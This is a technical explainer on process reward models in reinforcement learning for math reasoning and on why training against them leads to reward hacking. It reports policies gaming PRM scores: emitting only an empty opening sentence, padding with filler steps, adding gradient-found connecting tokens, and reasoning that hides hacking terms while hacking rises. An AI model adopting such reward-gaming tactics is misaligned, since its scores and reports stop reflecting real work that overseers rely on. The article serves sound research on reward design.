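# Reward hacking of learned process reward models and the cost of retraining them

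## What a process reward model is and where it sits in training

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores a piece of reasoning step by step. It takes a problem and a worked solution, usually written by a language model, and gives each step a number close to 1 if the step looks sound and close to 0 if it looks like a mistake. Most work on PRMs is in mathematics, where a solution divides fairly naturally into lines and one bad line can invalidate everything after it.

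A PRM's scores can be used to pick the best of several finished answers to the same question, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards whatever rated well. The designers want good reasoning (the true reward), but nobody can measure that directly across millions of attempts, so training maximises a measurable stand-in (the proxy reward). Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the reasoning stalls or gets worse.

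In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had not used a process reward model (PRM) to train its reasoning model R1, partly because of reward hacking. It added that retraining the PRM takes additional resources and complicates the rest of the training process. To judge that objection, readers need to know what happens in a round of training and where a PRM's scores come from.

### One round of training

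In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, and one complete answer sampled from it is called a rollout. A rollout is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). A step is a series of tokens within the rollout, such as a line of algebra or a sentence, and researchers have to decide where each step ends.

Each round samples rollouts, scores them, computes advantages and updates the policy, in that order. The version that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, over 10,400 updates, for R1-Zero, a variant that began reinforcement learning without first imitating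 worked examples. That makes more than five million rollouts, each of which needs a score.

Once every rollout $i$ has a reward $r_i$, the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage states how much better a rollout did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 rollouts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change any token's probability. GRPO uses the group's mean as its baseline, so it doesn't need the extra network that its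 predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains to predict the reward an answer will earn. That network is typically about as large as the policy.

If all sixteen rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the group contributes nothing. If only one is right, its advantage rises to almost 3.9 because the standard deviation shrinks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If a learned scorer gives half the group 0.81 and the other half 0.79, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. A tiny and possibly meaningless difference in scores then affects the update as strongly as a real difference in correctness.

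GRPO also subtracts a penalty from its objective, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. It estimates the divergence at each token as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when they differ. Shao and colleagues describe a KL penalty as the standard way to keep PPO from over-optimising a reward model. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model is most likely to score correctly.

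Developers choose the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set it to 0.001 and made the latest policy the new reference every 400 updates, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting it. Some recent work on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty.

### What does the scoring

The reward in that round can come from a program or from a trained network. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the output with known truth. For R1's mathematics questions, the program gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming-contest problems, it ran the submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics data because their correctness is hard to determine. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*,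 a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), notes that such checkers are limited because they need problems with accessible answers and many give feedback only at the end.

Once trained, a learned scorer doesn't need an answer key. An outcome reward model is a network that gives a whole answer one score, $r = R_\theta(p, \tau)$, where $p$ is the problem and $\tau$ is the full solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step given the problem and the steps before it, $r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$.

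Step scores are attractive because they help with credit assignment, which is how reward is divided among the steps of a rollout. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward gives every step in a rollout the same advantage. If a mistake in the tenth step makes the answer wrong, the nine sound steps before it are penalized along with it. A mistake in the middle of a rollout is reinforced if the rollout still reaches the right answer by luck. A verifiable reward is therefore a proxy too, since it checks only the answer and not the reasoning.

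With a PRM, the signal can differ from step to step. In the process version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* uses a PRM to score every step of every rollout in the group, normalises the scores by the mean and standard deviation of all of them, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The signal for a token near the start therefore depends on all the steps that follow, while for one near the end it depends only on the last step or so.

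### Where the step labels come from

Training a PRM requires solutions whose steps have been labelled. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI had people label each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, as positive, negative or neutral. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress, and everything else is negative. The paper's main text instead describes neutral as a label for ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid, so even human labelling did not have a single clear definition of a good step.

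The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test. For most of the collection, they stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step. Shao and colleagues report that roughly 20% of the labels are wrong, but their source is a comment in the dataset's issue tracker.

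Lightman and colleagues sent labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, rather than a random sample, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM between each of ten rounds of collection. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM in place of the humans, this tactic made each label about 2.6 times as useful. An attempt to keep retraining the selecting model in that simulation proved unstable, for reasons the team could not diagnose. Reinforcement learning can end up searching for much the same kind of solution, but it rewards the model being trained for producing them.

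The other way to get labels uses a second language model instead of people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) call this model the completer in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a step, they give the completer the solution through that step, have it write several continuations to the end, and check the final answers with a program. The share of continuations that reach the right answer is the Monte Carlo step label.

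Suppose a problem's answer is 14 and the third step of a solution needs a label. The completer writes eight continuations from that step, as *Math-Shepherd* does. Six of them end in 14, so the step scores 6/8 = 0.75. This estimate is coarse because eight samples allow only nine possible scores, and the standard error at 0.75 is about 0.15. A step with a true success rate of 0.6 could easily get the same score.

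A cruder version, the hard label, is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Our example gets a 1, as would a step from which only one continuation in eight happened to reach 14. On 160 steps from grade-school problems, hard labels based on four continuations per step agreed with the team's own marks 86% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of continuations grew. The team suspected false positives, since with enough tries even a bad step can lead to a correct answer. The share-based labels moved closer to the human marks as the number of continuations grew. The team still trained on hard labels because they fit a standard language-model pipeline and the resulting PRMs performed about equally well.

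A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely the completer is to reach the correct answer from a given step, not whether the step itself is correct. Liu and colleagues make this distinction central to their account of PRM training. A flawed step gets a high label if the completer usually recovers from it, and a correct first step on a hard problem gets a low one if the completer cannot finish the solution. The label therefore depends on the completer as well as the step, and *Math-Shepherd* found that larger completers gave better labels.

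Training on either sort of label is routine. After each step the network outputs a probability $r_i$, and training adjusts it to minimise the cross-entropy between those outputs and the labels $y_i$, here in the two-class form:

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\right]$$

This loss does not depend on the policy that will later train against the scores. The PRM is fitted to the solutions in its dataset, and its accuracy on other solutions is unknown. On MATH, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic labels was better at ranking answers from open models than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to its dataset being four times larger and to PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4, being unlike the ones to be ranked.

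### Ranking answers and supplying the reward

The evidence for PRMs is strongest when they are used only to rank answers. In best-of-N selection, a fixed model writes N answers, and the PRM scores them all and selects the highest-scoring one. Performance depends on the selection error, the probability that a scorer prefers the worse of two answers. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities together to score each solution and, searching over as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, solved 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 MATH problems. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics-contest exams, with 100 samples per question, their PRM picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. They state that they did no reinforcement learning, so citing the paper in favour of PRMs as a training reward goes beyond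 what they tested.

*Math-Shepherd* tested both uses. Training with PPO and a reward at the end of each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same procedure with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO also did better with step scores than with outcome scores in an experiment on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. So a PRM can supply a useful training reward, at least for small models and over runs of this length.

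Results in *Math-Shepherd* also suggest that a fixed PRM becomes less useful as its policy trains. Before reinforcement learning, picking Mistral-7B's answers by PRM score beat a majority vote on the MATH sample, 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterward the vote did better, 42.3% to 41.1%, though the PRM stayed ahead on the grade-school problems. *Math-Shepherd* concludes that the initial reward model, which had not been updated, was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. This falls short of reward hacking, since accuracy rose throughout. The *DeepSeekMath* team expected the same problem and tried continuing to train the reward model on fresh rollouts.

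When a scorer is used only to rank answers, a mistake affects the answer to one question and doesn't carry over to the next. In training, if the scorer mistakenly scores some habit of writing too highly, that habit becomes more common in the next batch of rollouts, where the scorer overrates it again.

### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out

Zhihong Shao and Peiyi Wang worked on *Math-Shepherd*, *DeepSeekMath* and R1, so DeepSeek's rejection of PRMs came from people who had experience with the method. The R1 paper, which DeepSeek later revised, discusses PRMs in a supplement on unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons for rejecting them.

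- In general reasoning it is hard to say what a step is. A line of algebra is an easy case. A long passage in which the model doubts itself, backtracks and tries something else is not.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labelling may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes additional resources and complicates the whole training pipeline.

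The material on labels above supports the first two reasons fairly well. The paragraph gives no training curve, failure rate or cost figure for the last reason. It cites a 2022 study of reward-model overoptimisation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which did not concern PRMs. The paper's main text describes neural reward models as "susceptible" to hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, which is a weaker claim than the paragraph's "inevitably" and would not rule PRMs out.

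DeepSeek's own practice fits the milder wording. For mathematics, code and logic, it used programs that checked answers and format. But no program can check whether a reply is helpful, so *DeepSeek-R1* describes two learned reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The company used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because it found that more updates with them may lead to hacking. This limit makes sense if the risk grows with the number of updates, since a reward model that failed immediately would be no use even for 400.

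People who repeat the supplement's verdict often leave out its caveats. DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at reranking a model's top answers and can help guide a search, but says that in its own large-scale experiments the benefit was small relative to the added computation. Before listing its failures, it also warns that they do not show that these approaches cannot produce good reasoning models. Liu and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature, concluding that PRMs often beat outcome models at selection and search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

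DeepSeek's position leaves three claims to test. The first is that hacking is unavoidable once a learned PRM supplies the reward. A long training run in which true accuracy kept pace with the PRM's score would count heavily against it. The second is that retraining the PRM is costly, which depends on how much the labels, compute and engineering cost and how often the PRM must be retrained. The third, implicit in DeepSeek's choice of rule-based rewards, is that programmed checks avoid both problems. R1's checks covered only the final answer and the format. A stage check is a deterministic program that tests an intermediate result against known truth or a fixed rule. It would apply the same idea inside the rollout, where so far only a PRM has given any signal.

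## Why training against a learned scorer exposes its errors

DeepSeek's statement that a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking could mean that every imperfect scorer can be hacked, or that training against one reliably leads to hacking. Mathematical analysis can show that hacking is possible, and it nearly always is. Experiments are needed to show whether training leads to hacking in practice and how soon, and researchers have run far fewer of them on PRMs than on scorers of whole answers.

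### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. It compares policies, not single answers. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ the average it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

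$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and makes things worse. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. This proxy reward is hackable because it reverses the owner's ranking of the two plans. Rewarding the robot for both the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of any two of the eight possible cleaning plans, so a proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect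 but unhackable proxy exists for almost any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a condition missing from that proof, and the condition excludes only degenerate lists.

A language model picks each token at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by any amount, so it isn't limited to a finite list of plans. If the robot can also act at random with adjustable probabilities, the safe proxy is no longer safe. For example, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

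Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If a set contains some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already score near the maximum doesn't avoid the problem, because small changes are possible there too.

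A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on parallel flat surfaces. If the proxy's surfaces tilt even slightly relative to those of the true reward, moving in some direction raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

A PRM can rank every individual answer correctly and still be hackable, so good rankings on a test set don't make it safe to train against. Suppose a careful proof is worth 1, a sloppy one 0.3 and nonsense 0, and the PRM scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. A policy that writes careful proofs half the time and nonsense the other half has a true and a proxy reward of 0.5. A policy that always writes sloppy proofs has a true reward of 0.3 and a proxy reward of 0.8. The proxy reward therefore favors the second policy, even though its true reward is lower.

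The theorem has limited bearing on DeepSeek's choice because it covers any imperfect reward, including a program's check of the final answer. It also assumes that a policy's probabilities in one situation can change independently of those in every other. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so the theorem applies to it only loosely.

Skalse and colleagues also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition does not depend on the path training takes. In the proof example, the policy that always writes careful proofs still has the highest proxy reward, and a run that kept improving its proxy reward would end at that policy.

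### How a rare error becomes a habit

Suppose a PRM gives top marks to any solution containing a certain phrase, whether or not the mathematics is right, and that the untrained policy writes the phrase in one sample out of 10,000. Someone testing the PRM on a thousand solutions would probably never see it. The chance that at least one of $n$ samples contains the phrase is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

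For a system that writes 8 answers and keeps the best, the chance that the phrase appears is about 0.08% per question. A training step in *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 rollouts, which raises the chance to about 5% per step. Over the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training, the phrase would appear about 530 times even if its frequency never changed.

But the phrase's frequency changes during training. Suppose it appears in one rollout in a group of 16, and the other 15 are wrong and score close to zero. GRPO then gives the rollout with the phrase an advantage of almost +3.9, and the update makes its tokens more likely. If, for illustration, each appearance doubled the phrase's probability, the average wait between appearances would fall from 20 steps to 10 and then to 5. After five appearances, and fewer than 40 steps, the phrase would be in about one rollout in 300 and would show up in four out of five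 batches. If each appearance raised the probability by 10% instead, reaching that frequency would take about 210 steps, which is still a small part of a run like R1-Zero's.

How strongly training reinforces the phrase depends heavily on the other rollouts in the group. If seven of them are correct and also score near 1, the rollout with the phrase gets an advantage of only +1, as they do, so training reinforces honest solutions along with the trick. On problems that the policy can't solve, training reinforces only the trick. The policy never learns to exploit some rare errors, because a KL penalty works against any change and updates to other tokens can lower the phrase's probability again between appearances.

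Training against a PRM produces more cases where it scores too generously, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well. If the PRM wrongly gives a valid method a low score, training makes that method rarer, and the policy soon produces few examples that could reveal the mistake. Accuracy on a fixed test set measures neither effect.

Rare errors can also affect the ranking of answers. In OpenAI's search over 1,860 solutions per problem, the phrase would appear in at least one solution for about 17% of problems, though each mistake would affect only one problem.

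As high-scoring habits spread, the policy's text also becomes less like the solutions that the scorer learned from. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimisation pushes a policy towards text that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The scorer's error rate therefore tends to rise as training proceeds, so developers cannot rely on a single measurement taken at the start.

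Most discussion of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning and others die out has been qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a formal way to measure the training pressures that cause these changes.

### Overoptimisation of whole-answer scorers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which DeepSeek cites for its claim, was an attempt to measure this decline. The researchers needed to know the true quality of answers at many points in many training runs, and human judgements would have cost too much. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,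 on 90% of those comparisons.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by picking the best of $n$ answers. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, the team measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gold score then followed two simple formulas:

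$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains at first from following the proxy, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

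The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its slope is zero and its height is $\beta d^*$. If the formula still holds that far out, the gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times $d^*$ and roughly 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses only part of the benefit.

Larger reward models did better because their $\beta$ was smaller, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly depended on size. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 7.4$, and cutting $\beta$ to $1/4$ moves the peak to about 20 and doubles its height. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and training on the same data four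 times had no effect on the gold score. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They compare the penalty's effect to stopping early, and caution that the finding may depend on their settings. If it holds, the penalty is hard to rely on as a safeguard. A penalty of the right strength could hold a policy near the peak gold score, but in a real run developers have no gold model with which to find that peak.

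Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to drift. Suppose, for example, that longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data. A proxy that learned to favour length will keep rewarding it long after extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the true score on average, but by less than expected. If the noise and the true score had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would raise the true score by half a point on average.

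They also used their formula to estimate how much fresh reward models would raise the gold score. If a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stretches, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where the gold score peaks with a single reward model, using two in turn would raise it by about 69%. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. The team expected it to fail for very short stretches.

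Two later studies support the general shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so there is little reason to rely on the exact formula.

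Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With $M$ comparisons to train the reward model and a limit of $K$ on the policy's KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Researchers tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If the KL divergence $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, developers leave some of the data's value unused; if it's much larger, they risk over-optimising. Doubling the KL divergence that the data can support requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and increases the gain by only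 about 41%.

That is a discouraging requirement for making one fixed scorer safe over a longer run. But the theory behind the rule assumes that someone picks the pairs to compare before knowing anything about their quality. Labelling the policy's latest rollouts violates that assumption, because those rollouts already reflect what the old scorer rated highly.

None of these studies involved a PRM. Their proxies gave one score to a whole answer and learned from preferences between answers, and the tasks were mostly general requests rather than step-by-step proofs. DeepSeek's claim that a PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking therefore extends the 2022 result from answers to steps. This is plausible, because a PRM is also a fixed network trained on a limited dataset, and a solution with twenty steps gives it twenty chances to be wrong. But the curves rise before they fall, so a run that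 ends before the peak avoids the decline. *DeepSeek-R1* more accurately states in its limitations section that a reward assigned by a model becomes more open to exploitation as training goes on.

### Testing PRMs with edited solutions

The most direct evidence on PRMs themselves comes from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026), which tested openly available PRMs from two Chinese model families, Skywork and Qwen. Skywork's PRM, which comes in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the team used its last step score as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's PRM, which has 7 billion parameters, is designed to find the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score.

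They began by editing existing solutions and recording how the scores changed. Some edits changed only the style, while others damaged the logic, for instance by pairing a solution with an unrelated question or inserting an unjustified assumption. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the team checked the pairs with the largest score changes by hand. A good PRM's scores should stay the same after a style edit and change sharply after a logic edit. The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

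| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely affected either PRM's scores, but their response to logical errors was inconsistent. Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average when a solution contained an unjustified assumption. Qwen's score barely changed when the question was removed, even though a PRM is supposed to assess whether a solution answers the question.

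Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and not verifiers of reasoning. That goes too far for Qwen, since a fluency detector would not lower its score by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. They also say the two PRMs have opposite weaknesses, with Skywork reliably catching unrelated questions and Qwen mostly missing them. The paper's averages are hard to reconcile with that, because Qwen's score fell by more than Skywork's. It is safer to conclude that both PRMs miss many logical errors.

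Next, the team used the PRM's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens that maximised its scores on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 contest.

With 100 tokens, the attack raised the average score that the small Skywork model gave the 2025 solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. With 50 tokens, the average reached 0.529. The most effective sequences were mostly connecting words, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. On the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens raised the average only from 0.320 to 0.377, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

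Qwen's score fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the rule of scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step, since raising one step's score has no effect if another stays low. But the search also lowered Qwen's score on the 2024 solutions, whose scores it was trying to raise, from 0.658 to 0.437. The result is weak evidence that Qwen is robust, because the search failed at its own task.

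Gradient attacks of this kind show how bad a scorer's errors can be, but a policy in training has no access to the scorer's gradients and can only come across the errors by sampling.

### Training against the scores

In their last test, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on the 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy dropped to zero.

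To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, the team had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 contest and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If training had improved the reasoning, the new wording should have made little difference. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's 0.641. After rewording, the trained policy's score fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

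$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, but that doesn't mean the reasoning improved. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of this content was probably elaborate working that didn't reach a correct answer, which matches the team's description of the outputs. The 43% figure is better read as only the part of the hack that rewording can remove.

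This was hard to predict from the first experiment, where rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered the smaller model's scores by 0.169. Part of the difference may come from the size of the PRM. Still, style can have almost no effect on a PRM's scores for the solutions people usually test it on, even when the particular style that training produces has a large effect.

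A PRM grades what a policy writes down, and training pressure on that text can change it without improving the policy's behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a related finding from Google's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small run that put training pressure on written reasoning, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

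By the end of the run with the Qwen PRM, the policy responded to every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM gave this sentence a perfect score, although it contains no mathematics.

The high score makes sense because the PRM scores each step from only the question, the earlier steps and the step itself. The sentence is a good opening, similar to those of many correct solutions, and nothing in the input indicates that the solution stops there. It also contains no mistakes for the PRM to detect, which is what the PRM was trained to do. The team's scoring rule then took the lowest score among the steps, so the single step's score stood, whereas each further step could have lowered the result.

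A PRM that estimates the chance of success should be less vulnerable to this trick, because an opening sentence does not make a hard problem easier. The policy in the Skywork run avoided the empty sentence but learned another way to score well.

These runs are a severe and in one respect unfair test, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hardly solve any AIME problems to begin with. Almost none of its rollouts contained sound reasoning to reinforce, which is when a scoring error has the largest advantage. The PRMs may also have been less accurate than usual on problems this hard. By contrast, *Math-Shepherd* trained a larger policy against a PRM on easier problems, and the policy's accuracy rose.

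The paper doesn't include a comparison run with correct final answers as the reward, which would have shown whether the policy could learn anything from these problems. It gives detailed settings for the token search but not for the GRPO runs, so the strength of any KL penalty is unknown.

The difficulty of the problems is a better explanation for the Skywork result than for the Qwen result, because an empty sentence would presumably score just as well on an easy question. The weakest step in a correct solution to that question might score 0.98, and a gap of 0.02 can be enough to favour the empty sentence because GRPO rescales the differences within each group. A program that required a correct final answer would have given the empty sentence no reward, but these runs used only the PRM's score.

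## How step scores are added up and which shortcuts each rule rewards

A PRM scores each step, and the policy controls how many steps it writes, so any rule for combining the scores also affects which answer length gets the highest reward. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step, and as a result the policy they trained against the Qwen PRM stopped after one empty sentence. If they had added up the step scores instead, that sentence would have received a lower reward than most full solutions.

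### From step scores to a return

Reinforcement learning credits a step with more than its own reward. The return of a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the rollout. If a PRM gives $n$ steps the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the usual return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps. The examples below use $\gamma = 1$, so later steps count in full. Subtracting a baseline from the return gives the advantage.

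Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which add up to 3.5. The policy then appends six restatements of what it has already shown. Because they are true, the PRM scores each at 0.95, and the sum rises to 9.2 although the solution is no better. The minimum step score stays at 0.8. The table compares five ways of scoring the whole solution and adds a third answer that consists only of a harmless opening sentence, which the PRM scores at 0.98.

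| Rule | Four steps | With six restatements | One opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 9.2 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Padding a solution with filler steps raises the sum, the mean and the last-step score. It lowers the product, which OpenAI's team used to rank solutions, and does not change the minimum. But every rule except the sum gives its highest score to a one-sentence reply that solves nothing, so none of the five rules guards against both shortcuts.

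### Padding under a plain sum

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented padding. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on mathematics questions with known answers. The policy earned 5 for a correct answer, plus the sum of its step scores from a PRM trained on hard labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

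With the reward for correct answers alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, and solutions had become much longer. In one example, the policy had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote short headings, such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), and then kept adding steps of one word or an emoji. The return reached 146, about 29 times the value of a correct answer.

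The PRM gave some of those last steps only 0.12 to 0.20, so its scores partly reflected that the steps were worthless. Summing scores between 0 and 1 still rewards adding such steps, because any score above zero raises the total. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 did not prevent this.

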